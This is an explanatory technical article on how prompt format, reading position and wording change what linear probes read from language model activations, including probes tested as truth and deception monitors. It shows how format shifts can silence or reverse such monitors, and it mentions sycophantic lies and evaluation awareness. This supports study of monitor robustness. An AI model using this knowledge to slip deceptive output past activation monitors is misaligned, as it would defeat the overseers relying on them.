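# How Prompt Format Affects Reading Concepts from Language Model Activations

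## What a probe reads and where the format enters

A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to estimate whether a concept is present, such as truth in a statement or deception in an answer. Researchers use probes to study how models represent concepts. They also test them as monitors, because a probe works from the model's internal state and might catch something that the written output conceals. But activations also depend on format, which is everything about an input that can vary while the content to be judged stays the same. For example, the same claim can reach a model as a bare sentence, after a question or inside a chat message, and each version produces different activations.

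### From text to activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns a sequence of tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$ into a sequence of vectors $h^{(0)}_1,\dots,h^{(0)}_n$, called embeddings, and each of its $L$ layers turns the vectors it receives into new ones (notation from *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The model therefore has one vector $h^{(j)}_i$, called an activation, for every token $i$ at every layer $j$. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 entries. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) describes the activation as a running sum of the token's embedding and everything the model's attention and feed-forward blocks have added up to that layer.

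Context comes in through the attention blocks, which carry information only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "The city of Paris is in France." the activation at "France" can depend on "Paris", but not the reverse. Text placed before a statement can therefore change every activation inside it, while text placed after it leaves those activations unchanged and adds tokens whose activations a probe may read instead.

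### Training a linear probe

To train a probe, a researcher collects labelled examples, runs each one through the model and keeps the activation at a chosen layer and token. A linear probe scores that activation by a weighted sum of its entries. The most common way to find the weights is logistic regression. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a version that first subtracts the average training activation $\mu$:

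$$p(\text{true}\mid h)=\sigma\big(w\cdot(h-\mu)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. For simple statements about cities, Poulis and colleagues trained on 1,116 examples and tested on 478 others. The vector $w$ is the truth direction, and changing an activation affects its score only through the component of the change along $w$.

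A difference-of-means probe needs no fitting at all. It takes the average activation of the true statements, $\mu^+$, and subtracts the average of the false ones, $\mu^-$:

$$\theta=\mu^+-\mu^-,\qquad \text{score}(h)=\theta\cdot h$$

Marks and Tegmark (2023) introduced this as "mass-mean probing" in *The Geometry of Truth*. They explained that the result can differ from logistic regression when the sentences also vary along a direction that is unrelated to truth but overlaps with the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts $w$ to cancel the interference, which improves accuracy on similar data, while $\theta$ still points from one average to the other. Multiplying $\theta$ by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix makes a similar adjustment. For Gaussian data with the same covariance in both classes, they proved that the corrected vector points in the same direction as the logistic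 one.

In Marks and Tegmark's larger models, logistic regression and difference-of-means probes classified statements about equally well, but their directions could differ in how much they changed the model's output. Marks and Tegmark trained both probes on city statements, then added each direction to LLaMA-2-13B's activations for false Spanish translations. The logistic regression direction moved the model's output 13% of the way from false to true, while the difference-of-means direction moved it 77%. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the effects were nearly equal (55% and 58%). Good classification therefore does not establish that the model relies on the direction the probe has found.

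### Two ways to score a probe

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. The positives are whatever the probe is meant to detect, such as true statements for a truth probe or deceptive messages for a deception monitor. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0 is an exactly reversed one. A more practical measure, recall at 1% false positives, is the share of positives the probe catches when the alarm threshold is set so that 1% of negatives trigger it.

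A probe can have a high AUROC but low recall at a 1% false-positive rate. For example, suppose a probe scores 10 deceptive messages and 100 harmless ones. Two of the deceptive messages score above every harmless one, while the other 8 score below five harmless messages and above the remaining 95. The deceptive message scores higher in $2\times100+8\times95=960$ of the 1,000 possible deceptive-harmless pairs, so AUROC is 0.96. But a 1% false-positive rate allows only one false alarm. At that threshold the probe catches only the 2 top-scoring deceptive messages, so recall is 20%.

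Real probes behave like this too. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) took transcripts of AI agents doing everyday computer tasks, replayed them through an open model, and trained probes to find misleading reports. In one result, the AUROC was 0.979, but recall was 18.9% at a 1% false positive rate and 56.8% at 2%.

AUROC also ignores any shift that affects all scores equally. If a new format adds the same amount to every score, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a threshold carried over from the old format may now flag everything or nothing. Accuracy figures can also miss such shifts if the experiment removes them beforehand. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, subtracted the mean activation separately for each format and topic before testing. A probe tested this way cannot be applied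 directly to a single new input, as they acknowledge, because someone would first have to work out the right mean.

A classifier with thousands of weights might be able to separate almost anything. To check this, Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained probes on statements about animals. The probes reached AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on held-out statements, compared with 1.0 with the real weights, so what they detected in the real model came from the model's training.

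### One statement in four formats

The running example is the sentence "The city of Paris is in France." In the bare format, the model receives only this sentence, and the probe reads the activations at the final full stop.

Poulis and colleagues also put the sentence after the question "Is the following correct?" and a line break, then added the cue "Answer:", so the last token becomes a colon. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used a related format. They joined real questions that invite common misconceptions to candidate answers, and also read the last token.

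Chat models use special tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) puts a request for a fact in the user's turn and the statement in the assistant's turn, as though the model had written it. The probe reads the activations at the token that ends the assistant's turn.

Adding a question at the end moves the reading position even later. In *Did You Lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) follow the model's reply with a question about whether its last message was a lie, and read the activation at the token where the model answers yes or no. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens append a fixed phrase that asks for a judgement on the conversation, and read the last activation of the whole input. We call fixed text around every input a wrapper, and a wrapper that comes only after the input a suffix.

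| Format | What the model processes | Token the probe reads |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | The sentence alone | The full stop |
| After a question | "Is the following correct?", the sentence, "Answer:" | The colon |
| Chat turn | A request for a fact, then the sentence as the assistant's reply | The end-of-turn marker |
| Closing question | A chat reply, then a question about whether it was a lie | The model's yes or no |

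### What changes when the format changes

The rows of that table differ in several ways. Template wording is the phrasing of the claim ("The city of Paris is in France" or "Paris is a French city"). An instruction tells the model to do something with the claim, such as judge it. Chat markup assigns the text to a speaker. Layout covers line breaks, numbering and labels such as "Q:" and "A:". Length is the amount of text, including any text between the claim and the token the probe reads. Reading position is which token or tokens the probe reads.

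Experiments often change many of these in one step. Moving from the bare sentence to the question format adds an instruction, a line break, a cue word and some length, and it swaps a full stop for a colon. When von Klinski and colleagues adapted an older truth probe to chat, they kept the training statements but put a request in front of them, added markup around them, and changed the reading position. The chat version does better on chat data, but comparing only those two probes doesn't show which change was responsible. The longer conversations of Ichmoukhamedov and Martens have the same problem. They put harmless small talk after a lie, and probes trained on short conversations then worked poorly. The small talk made the input longer, but it also moved the lie away from the token being read and made the last text the model processed harmless.

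Poulis and colleagues found that the truth directions for bare sentences differ from those for the question format, and they tested whether the punctuation caused this. They replaced the colon after "Answer" with a full stop and trained new probes. The new directions closely matched those from the colon version, especially in the later layers, where truth becomes readable. The colon therefore does not explain the difference, at least in this template.

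### Why the last token, and which last token

Most studies read the last token because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the final one can draw on the entire input. However, the model may not collect information about a sentence's truth there.

For direct evidence, Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and recorded how strongly the model favoured "TRUE" over "FALSE". Then they ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", saved its activations, and copied them into the Chicago run one at a time. If a copied activation pushed the verdict towards "TRUE", it carried relevant information. The activations that did this were in three places: over the city's name, over the last word of the statement and its full stop, and at the very end of the prompt, where the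 model was about to give its verdict. The group around the full stop suggests that the model stores a summary of the sentence there, and Marks and Tegmark placed their probe on the full stop. LLaMA-2-70B showed signs of such a summary for city statements but not for Spanish translations.

The same experiment shows why reading at a full stop differs from reading at a colon. A full stop closes a statement, whereas at the colon after "Answer" the model is preparing its next word, so the activation there may hold the coming answer as well as a summary of the sentence. Every activation also starts from the embedding of its own token, so it keeps a trace of that token whatever the sentence says. When Marks and Tegmark read the last word instead of the full stop, the main variation in the activations sometimes reflected the word itself, with statements ending in "China" forming a cluster regardless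 of truth.

Using the same token in every example avoids that problem. Von Klinski and colleagues chose the end-of-turn marker partly for this reason, since it has little meaning of its own. But training on a single token doesn't show how the probe behaves when the token changes. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, trained only on statements ending in a full stop, and Bürger reports that their general truth direction still worked reasonably well on other endings, such as an exclamation mark.

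Sadeghi and Becker compared probing the last token with probing all the tokens in three models. On true and false answers, the last token gave AUROCs of 0.957 to 0.969. Scoring every answer token and keeping the highest score lowered the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.10, while averaging the activations and refitting the probe lowered it by less than 0.02. For the sentiment of restaurant and shop reviews, averaging was if anything slightly better than the last token, perhaps because sentiment is spread through a whole review. The drop from scoring every token came from applying a direction learned only at the last token to other positions, so a probe trained on all the tokens might have done better.

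For long answers, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, locate the exact words that answer the question and probe at those words and at the tokens just before and after them.

### Truth directions and the trouble with "not"

Much of this work builds on experiments with bare statements. Marks and Tegmark built datasets from fixed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]." and "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'.", and found that true and false statements separated cleanly in the activations of the larger LLaMA-2 models. Probes trained on number comparisons reached over 95% accuracy on Spanish translations, which is hard to explain if the probes had learned only the wording of their templates.

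Earlier probes had already failed on sentences containing "not". Marks and Tegmark found that, in the middle layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction separating true from false city statements was nearly perpendicular to the direction separating true from false negated versions. Negation is not a change of format, because "The city of Paris is not in France." makes a different claim, but it is the best-understood example of a probe tracking the surface features of a sentence. True city statements without "not" tend to pair closely associated names and to be more probable as text. The correlation between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to a statement was 0.85 for these statements and −0.63 for the negated versions. Association and probability are confounds here, meaning features that accompany the label in the training data and that a probe may learn instead of the concept.

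Bürger and colleagues gave the failure a geometric explanation. They found two directions in the activations: a general one, $t_G$, which separates true from false in any statement, and a polarity-dependent one, $t_P$, which flips when the statement contains a negation. Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $p$ be $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then roughly

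$$\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P$$

Affirmative statements separate along $t_G+t_P$, and negated ones along $t_G-t_P$. A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the sum. Applied to negations, it gives true statements an advantage proportional to

$$(t_G+t_P)\cdot(t_G-t_P)=\lVert t_G\rVert^2-\lVert t_P\rVert^2$$

If the polarity-dependent part is larger, this number is negative, and the probe ranks false negations above true ones. Training on both affirmative and negated statements lets a probe isolate $t_G$.

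The problem is more serious in some models than in others. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, though any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success. They conclude that the failures are due more to the weaker models than to the probes.

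The relative strength of the general and polarity-dependent directions also depends on the layer, even within one model. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each direction explains. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explains about 0.38 of it and the general direction about 0.1. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues used, each explains about 0.33, and from the middle layers on the general direction dominates. Probe results show the same pattern. From layer 4 onward, a probe trained on affirmative city statements is almost perfect on new statements of the same kind, but between layers 4 and 10 its AUROC on the negated versions is close to 0.

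## How to measure what a change of format does to a reading

It takes more than one score to work out what a new format has done to a probe. The early-layer probes ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, and a new format can reverse a probe's ranking in the same way. It can also reduce the ranking to chance, or leave the ranking intact but make the threshold wrong.

### Four effects and three measurements

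Suppose a researcher trains a probe on bare statements, fixes a threshold, and then puts the same statements into a chat template. The template can change the activations in four ways:

- A shift adds the same amount to every score. True statements still score above false ones, but the old threshold is in the wrong place.
- A rotation moves the truth direction. True and false statements are as far apart as before, but the old probe picks up only part of the difference.
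- A reversal is a rotation so large that true statements now score below false ones.
- Shrinkage brings true and false activations closer together relative to the other variation among them, so no linear probe can separate them as well as before.

Three measurements are enough to tell these apart. Frozen-probe accuracy is the share of statements that the old probe classifies correctly at its old threshold. Frozen-probe AUROC uses the same scores but ignores the threshold. Refitted-probe AUROC comes from a new probe trained on labelled examples in the new format and tested on held-out ones. It shows whether truth is still linearly readable in that format.

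### A worked example

Suppose that in the original format, true statements have an average score of +2 along the truth direction and false statements have an average of −2. Individual activations vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the threshold between true and false is 0. If a new format rotates the truth direction by an angle $\theta$, the averages along the old direction become $+2\cos\theta$ and $-2\cos\theta$, while the standard deviation stays at 1.

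Now pick one true and one false statement at random. The difference between their scores has a mean of $4\cos\theta$ and a variance of $1+1=2$, so the probability that the true one scores higher is

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{4\cos\theta}{\sqrt2}\right)\approx\Phi(2.83\cos\theta)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. A cosine of 1 gives 0.998, a cosine of 0.5 gives 0.92, and a cosine of 0.1 gives 0.61. The ranking survives a rotation of 60° fairly well because the two classes were so far apart to begin with. Accuracy at the old threshold is $\Phi(2\cos\theta)$, which drops from 98% to 84% and then to 58%.

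The calculation works for any linear probe whose scores are roughly normal within each class. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) write it as $\Phi(\text{SNR}/\sqrt2)$, where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the distance between the two classes' average scores divided by the standard deviation within a class. They checked the scores of real probes and found them largely normal.

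A shift of 6 has a different effect from a rotation. It moves the average scores of true and false statements to +8 and +4, and leaves AUROC at 0.998. But almost every false statement now scores above 0, so the probe labels nearly every statement true, and its accuracy is about 50% if half the statements are true.

| Change in the new format | Frozen-probe accuracy | Frozen-probe AUROC | Refitted-probe AUROC |
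|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Shift of 6 | 50% | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Rotation to a cosine of 0.5 | 84% | 0.92 | 0.998 |
| Rotation to a cosine of 0.1 | 58% | 0.61 | 0.998 |
| Full reversal | 2% | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| Averages shrink to +0.5 and −0.5 | 69% | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The last row shows why a refitted probe is needed. The frozen probe's AUROC of 0.76 could come from the shrinkage or from a rotation to a cosine of 0.25. A refitted probe would distinguish the two, because its AUROC would return to 0.998 after the rotation but stay at 0.76 after the shrinkage.

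A real format change can have several effects at once. If both accuracy and AUROC fall, you can find how much of the accuracy loss came from the shift in scores by recomputing accuracy with the best threshold for the new format. Accuracy can also be misleading when positives are rare. If one message in 100 is deceptive and a new format lowers every score by 6, the monitor raises no alarms and is still 99% accurate.

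Refitting can also give misleading results. A probe refitted on too few examples may overfit and do badly, which looks like shrinkage. Testing only the layer that worked best in the old format can also look like shrinkage, since truth may now be readable at a different layer. A high AUROC after refitting shows only that something in the activations correlates with the label, and it may be a confound.

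### What cosine similarity shows

Many studies compare truth directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the worked example, the cosine determines the frozen-probe AUROC only because the activations vary equally in all directions. Real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others.

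Two probes can have a low cosine and still give almost identical scores. Probes with weights (1, 0) and (1, 5) have a cosine of 0.20, but if activations have a standard deviation of 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, the second axis barely affects the scores. Probes with a high cosine can also perform very differently. Weights of (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) have a cosine of 0.995. If the classes differ only along the first axis, as in the worked example, and a new format spreads activations along the second axis with a standard deviation of 100, the first probe keeps its AUROC of 0.998 while the second drops to 0.61.

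A better comparison weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, the weighted cosine between probes $u$ and $v$ is

$$\cos_\Sigma(u,v)=\frac{u^\top\Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}}$$

For the weights (1, 0) and (1, 5) above, the weighted cosine is 0.999. Ying and colleagues compared both kinds of cosine on 24 datasets, covering truthfulness, gender and general language tasks, with three models. For each pair of datasets, they trained a probe on one and measured its AUROC on the other. In every setting, the weighted cosine explained more than 93% of the variation in these AUROCs, while the ordinary cosine explained between 6% and 72%. They changed the dataset rather than the format, but the mathematics is the same. The relationship is weaker for difference-of-means probes, where the weighted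 cosine explained 79% of the variation. The method also needs a probe trained on labelled data from the new setting, and a researcher who has that data can measure transfer directly, so the method is more useful for explaining a transfer result than for replacing the test.

A low cosine between two probes' directions does not show that a model has two separate notions of truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on several kinds of truth at once, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this. The first five directions were mutually perpendicular, and each classified statements well across all of these kinds of truth. Two probes could pick different directions from such a set and have a cosine of 0, even though each would work on the other's data.

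Even poor transfer does not rule out a shared direction. In the same experiments, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. But a single probe trained on all the domains together did well on each.

A cosine between directions from different formats is also easier to interpret alongside the cosine between directions from the same format. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes for evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. The usual probe is a difference of means between prompts that announce a test and prompts that suggest ordinary use. Noël put identical task text into 36 combinations of the two framings. Directions from the same combination, built on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine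 of 0.9995. Directions from different combinations had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68°, so the choice of tasks cannot explain the disagreement. These directions are still related, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016.

In this design the framing partly defines the concept, so changing the framing changes more than the format. The true and false examples for a truth probe normally share the same template, which may make the probe's direction more stable.

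Noël's experiment also shows that testing only one format can mislead. Researchers have used these scores to ask whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the combination of framings. It was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15. Noël then estimated how reliably such a score could rank the models, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reliability would reach only 0.02 with unlimited test items but a single combination of framings, compared with 0.54 with unlimited framings. Four models are too few for precise estimates, but two other model families showed the same general pattern. Comparing models therefore requires varying the format as well as adding test items.

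### Averaging over tokens

The worked example applies to a probe that reads one token. Many probes instead average the activations of several tokens. For these probes, added text can change the reading even if it doesn't change the statement's own activations.

A linear probe's score is a weighted sum, so the score of the average activation is the average of the token scores. Suppose the tokens of a true statement score +2 on average and those of a false one −2, and a wrapper adds 30 tokens that each score 4. With a 10-token statement, the wrapper makes up three quarters of the tokens, so a true statement scores $0.25\times2+0.75\times4=3.5$ and a false one scores 2.5. With a 90-token statement, the wrapper makes up only a quarter, and the scores are 2.5 and −0.5, so the long true statement gets the same score as the short false one.

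When the statements differ in length, the wrapper makes the score depend on length. Averaging over the statement's tokens alone avoids this problem, though text before the statement can still change those tokens' activations. If all the statements had the same length, the wrapper would only shift and rescale the scores, which leaves AUROC unchanged.

In Noël's experiment, the cosine between different framings was 0.37 when the main analysis averaged over the prompt's tokens and 0.35 when only the last token was read, so averaging does not explain the disagreement between framings. Small choices about the procedure mattered more. Noël built 12 versions of the method that all fitted the published description. They differed in which layers they included, whether they dropped whitespace tokens before averaging, whether they shortened long prompts, and how the file encoded line breaks. These choices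 accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, more than any other single factor. A probe's description is therefore incomplete without the exact tokens used in training and testing.

### Statements with and without a question

Poulis and colleagues used nine tasks to compare bare statements with prompts that ask for a judgement. Six were about cities: single statements, negated statements, two statements joined by "and", and three counting tasks, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." The other three were equations with one, two or three operations, where the false answers were off by 1 to 10.

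Besides the bare format, Poulis and colleagues wrote four instructions. One asked "Is the following correct?", and another asked whether the statement was TRUE or FALSE. The other two asked whether the model could evaluate a statement or an arithmetic expression. All four ended with "Answer:". The main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and they repeated the tests on a smaller Llama model and two Gemma models.

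New probes trained on each format found a truth direction in all of them, although some instructions made it appear in later layers or lowered the best AUROC. For single, negated and joined statements about cities, the direction with an instruction was nearly perpendicular to the direction without one, but the directions for differently worded instructions closely matched one another. The instructions mainly rotated the truth direction, and whether the prompt asked for a judgement mattered much more than how the request was worded.

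Probes trained on the bare format and then frozen ranked examples less accurately when the prompt asked "Is the following correct?", and the size of the loss varied by task and layer. For single and negated city statements, AUROC dropped sharply, but only at certain layers. The drop was consistently large for the three counting tasks and smaller for arithmetic. Cosines were low throughout the early and middle layers, so transfer was not always poor when the directions were nearly perpendicular. AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so these results don't show whether the question also shifted the scores.

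The last token mattered, though not because of its punctuation. Changing the colon after "Answer" to a full stop had made little difference. When Poulis and colleagues removed "Answer:" and read the full stop at the end of the statement, the direction closely matched the one for bare statements. The question still came before the statement, so it cannot have caused the rotation on its own.

They also replaced the question with the meaningless "Green table running bright." or with "Read the following sentence.", keeping the prompt the same length and "Answer:" at the end. These prompts also rotated the direction, but less than the requests for a judgement. Moving the reading to "Answer:" therefore seems to cause part of the rotation, and asking about truth seems to add to it.

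Only the requests for a judgement improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. At layer 25, a probe trained on bare one-operation equations averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on the single, negated and joined city statements, and this rose to 1.0 when the prompts included a request for a judgement. The probe trained on two-operation equations transferred weakly in the bare format but reached 0.96 with such a request. The meaningless sentence and the request to read gave results similar to the bare format.

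Instructions did not always improve transfer. Under "Is the following correct?", the probe for three-operation equations scored only 0.59 on its own task and did not show the same gain in transfer. Instructions also did not help probes transfer to the harder counting tasks. The benefit varied between model families. In the Gemma models, the clearest gain was from counting to simple facts rather than from arithmetic to facts.

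### Typos, word order and translation

If a change of format only rotates the truth direction, a new probe trained on that format can still read truth. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked instead for a shrinking gap between true and false activations. They altered statements in various ways and trained a new probe on each version, so a drop in AUROC would suggest that the two had become harder to separate.

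One study tested ten models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo and OLMo-2 families on four datasets. Its changes to the statements included one to five random character errors, stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters, word order like Yoda's in *Star Wars*, negation, and translation into French and Spanish.

To put these alterations on one scale, Haller and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model. For a text of $N$ tokens $u_1,\dots,u_N$, it is

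$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i\mid u_{<i})\right)$$

High perplexity suggests that the text is unlike the model's training data. In a check against OLMo's public training data, versions of the statements whose phrases occurred more often in that data tended to have lower perplexity, with a correlation of −0.69.

They then fitted a line relating AUROC to perplexity for each model and dataset. On simple true-or-false statements, fresh probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 0.96 or higher and got worse as perplexity rose. The slope was about −0.45 for both linear and non-linear probes. It was steeper, at −0.64, for a method that asks the model whether the statement is correct and reads the probability of its answer. The linear-probe slopes varied widely between models:

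| Model | True-or-false statements | MMLU exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | −0.98 | −3.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.46 | −1.89 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | −0.84 | −0.66 |
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These numbers are slopes that relate a fall in AUROC to a rise in perplexity, so they can exceed 1 even though a loss in AUROC cannot. A steep slope can mean that AUROC fell a lot or that perplexity rose only a little. A flat slope is also ambiguous, because a probe that starts near chance has little room to get worse. For this reason, Haller and colleagues left Llama-3.2-1B, whose AUROC started at 0.59, out of their comparison of model sizes. The results support a widespread decline in AUROC better than they support any ranking of the models.

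Some of the alterations may have changed the content as well as the format. One wrong letter turns "Iran" into "Iraq", and five random errors can make a short sentence hard to understand. A lower AUROC may then correctly reflect damage to the claim. Stray punctuation preserves the claim but is unlikely in ordinary use, as Haller and colleagues acknowledge.

An accurate translation is a change of format, since the claim stays the same. But the translation software could make mistakes, and the model might have learned less in French or Spanish. Perplexity is also a poor measure of the size of this change, because translation barely raised it while AUROC fell considerably.

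Negating a statement changes its claim, but negated statements help explain the earlier failures of frozen probes on "not". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fresh probes did as well on negated statements as on the originals. True and false negations are therefore still easy to separate, and the frozen probes fail because they use the wrong direction.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested whether probes respond to the meaning of "not" or only to the presence of an extra token. They probed 16 models on pairs of harmful and safe statements that differed by a "not", then replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Separation and consistency scores got worse for the models that had scored well with "not", which suggests that the probes of those models had responded to its meaning.

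Haller and colleagues also tested whether gaps in the model's knowledge explained the decline. They kept only the MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had answered correctly. AUROC was higher on these questions but fell at a similar rate, with a slope of −0.67 compared with −0.53 for the full set, so gaps in its knowledge alone don't explain the decline. But the model had answered the original questions, not the altered ones. If the typos stopped it from understanding a question, the probe's lower score would be a correct reading of the model. Asking the model to answer the altered versions would help show whether this happened.

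Haller and colleagues chose each probe's layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. If altering the statements made truth readable at another layer, their results would overstate the shrinkage.

### Changes of writing style

Paraphrasing is a more natural test than adding typos, but Haller and colleagues considered it difficult to automate reliably. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to paraphrase 500 medical exam questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, abbreviated clinical notes and casual internet writing. The text around each paraphrase stayed the same, including a yes-or-no question about whether the answer was correct, and the probe read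 the last token of that question.

Probes trained on the textbook style had an average AUROC of 0.775 on new textbook questions, across four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Without retraining, the same probes scored about 0.10 lower on the other three styles, with the largest drop on clinical notes. These figures use the best layer for each style, and other ways of choosing the layer gave drops between 0.08 and 0.16.

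A refitted probe with enough data should do at least as well as a frozen one, so shrinkage can explain no more than the frozen probe's loss. Truth was therefore not much harder to read in the clinical notes and casual versions, even though their wording was less familiar to the model, with six to seven times the perplexity of the original questions.

The thresholds were much less stable than the rankings. In one model, the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across the four styles, on a scale from 0 to 1. AUROC does not measure this kind of change. Some of the variation may be noise, because each style had only 200 test items.

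Mishra and colleagues also show how to separate the effect of a change of format from that of a change of dataset. Their frozen probes lost 0.21 AUROC on questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical exam questions. To test whether question format was responsible, they had 100 of these questions rewritten in the format of the training set, with the answers unchanged. AUROC barely changed, from 0.561 to 0.559, so the format was not the problem. They suspect the loss came from the way the exam's wrong answers were written.

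### Template choice in unsupervised probes

A researcher who uses labelled examples at least specifies what the probe should separate. In earlier work, researchers tried to find a model's knowledge without labels, and changing the template could change which feature the probe detected.

One such method, contrast-consistent search, presents each question twice, once with a positive answer ($x^+$) and once with a negative one ($x^-$). It trains a probe $p$ to give the two versions probabilities that add up to 1, while avoiding 0.5 for both. For each question, it minimises

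$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),p(x^-)\}^2$$

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that these conditions do not single out truth. If $h$ is 1 for questions that have a given yes-or-no property and 0 for the rest, then setting $p(x^+)=h$ and $p(x^-)=1-h$ makes both terms zero. A probe for any such property can therefore meet the conditions perfectly, and which property the method finds depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure.

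They tested three templates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The default was a question about whether an answer was true or false. The second began with instructions to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths, and the third attributed the same instructions to a "Professor Smith". With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy was poor under the default and better under the other two. The improvement was largest for two simpler unsupervised methods, one based on the main direction of variation and the other on clustering. The differences were less systematic in the other two models.

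In a more artificial experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The unsupervised methods classified the reviews as positive or negative with high accuracy without the added words, but their accuracy fell to 50% with them. The two simpler methods separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, as did contrast-consistent search from many of its random starting points. Logistic regression with labels still worked well, so the model's activations had kept the information about the reviews, but the added words had become the more prominent feature.

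## How to check whether a probe has learned the format

In the "Banana" and "Shed" experiment, logistic regression still found the sentiment of the reviews because Farquhar and colleagues had added the two words at random. If "Banana" had appeared only on positive reviews, a probe trained on sentiment labels could have learned to detect the word instead of the sentiment. Testing the probe on new reviews with the same pairing would not have revealed the mistake.

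### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

Suppose every true statement in a dataset is a bare sentence, and every false one appears between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". The final token, where the probe reads activations, is then a full stop for every true statement and a colon for every false one. The probe can classify every held-out example correctly by telling these two tokens apart, because the held-out examples pair format and label in the same way.

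The algebra is the same as for "not". Let $y$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $f$ be $+1$ for the bare format and $-1$ for the question format. If $u$ is the part of the activation that depends on truth and $v$ the part that depends on format, then apart from noise and a constant, the activation is

$$x=y\,u+f\,v$$

In the training data $f=y$, so a difference-of-means probe learns a direction proportional to $u+v$. If $v$ is longer than $u$, swapping the pairing of $f$ and $y$ reverses the probe's ranking, as with negated statements.

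Suppose $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 3. With the usual pairing, true statements score $1+9=10$ and false ones score −10. With the pairing swapped, true statements score $1-9=-8$ and false ones score +8. The probe is therefore very accurate on held-out data with the usual pairing, but it ranks the swapped examples backwards. Its held-out accuracy would be almost as high if $u$ were zero and the activations contained no information about truth.

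Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. But if both labels appear equally often in both formats, $v$ cancels out of the difference between the averages, and the probe learns $u$.

### Crossing format with label

The basic check uses a two-by-two table of label by format. Most datasets fill only two of the four cells, with each label in its own format. The researcher fills the other two, usually by putting content from each class into the other class's format, and then tests a probe trained on the original cells on these new examples. A probe that reads the concept will classify them correctly, while one that reads the format will give them the label that originally went with their format.

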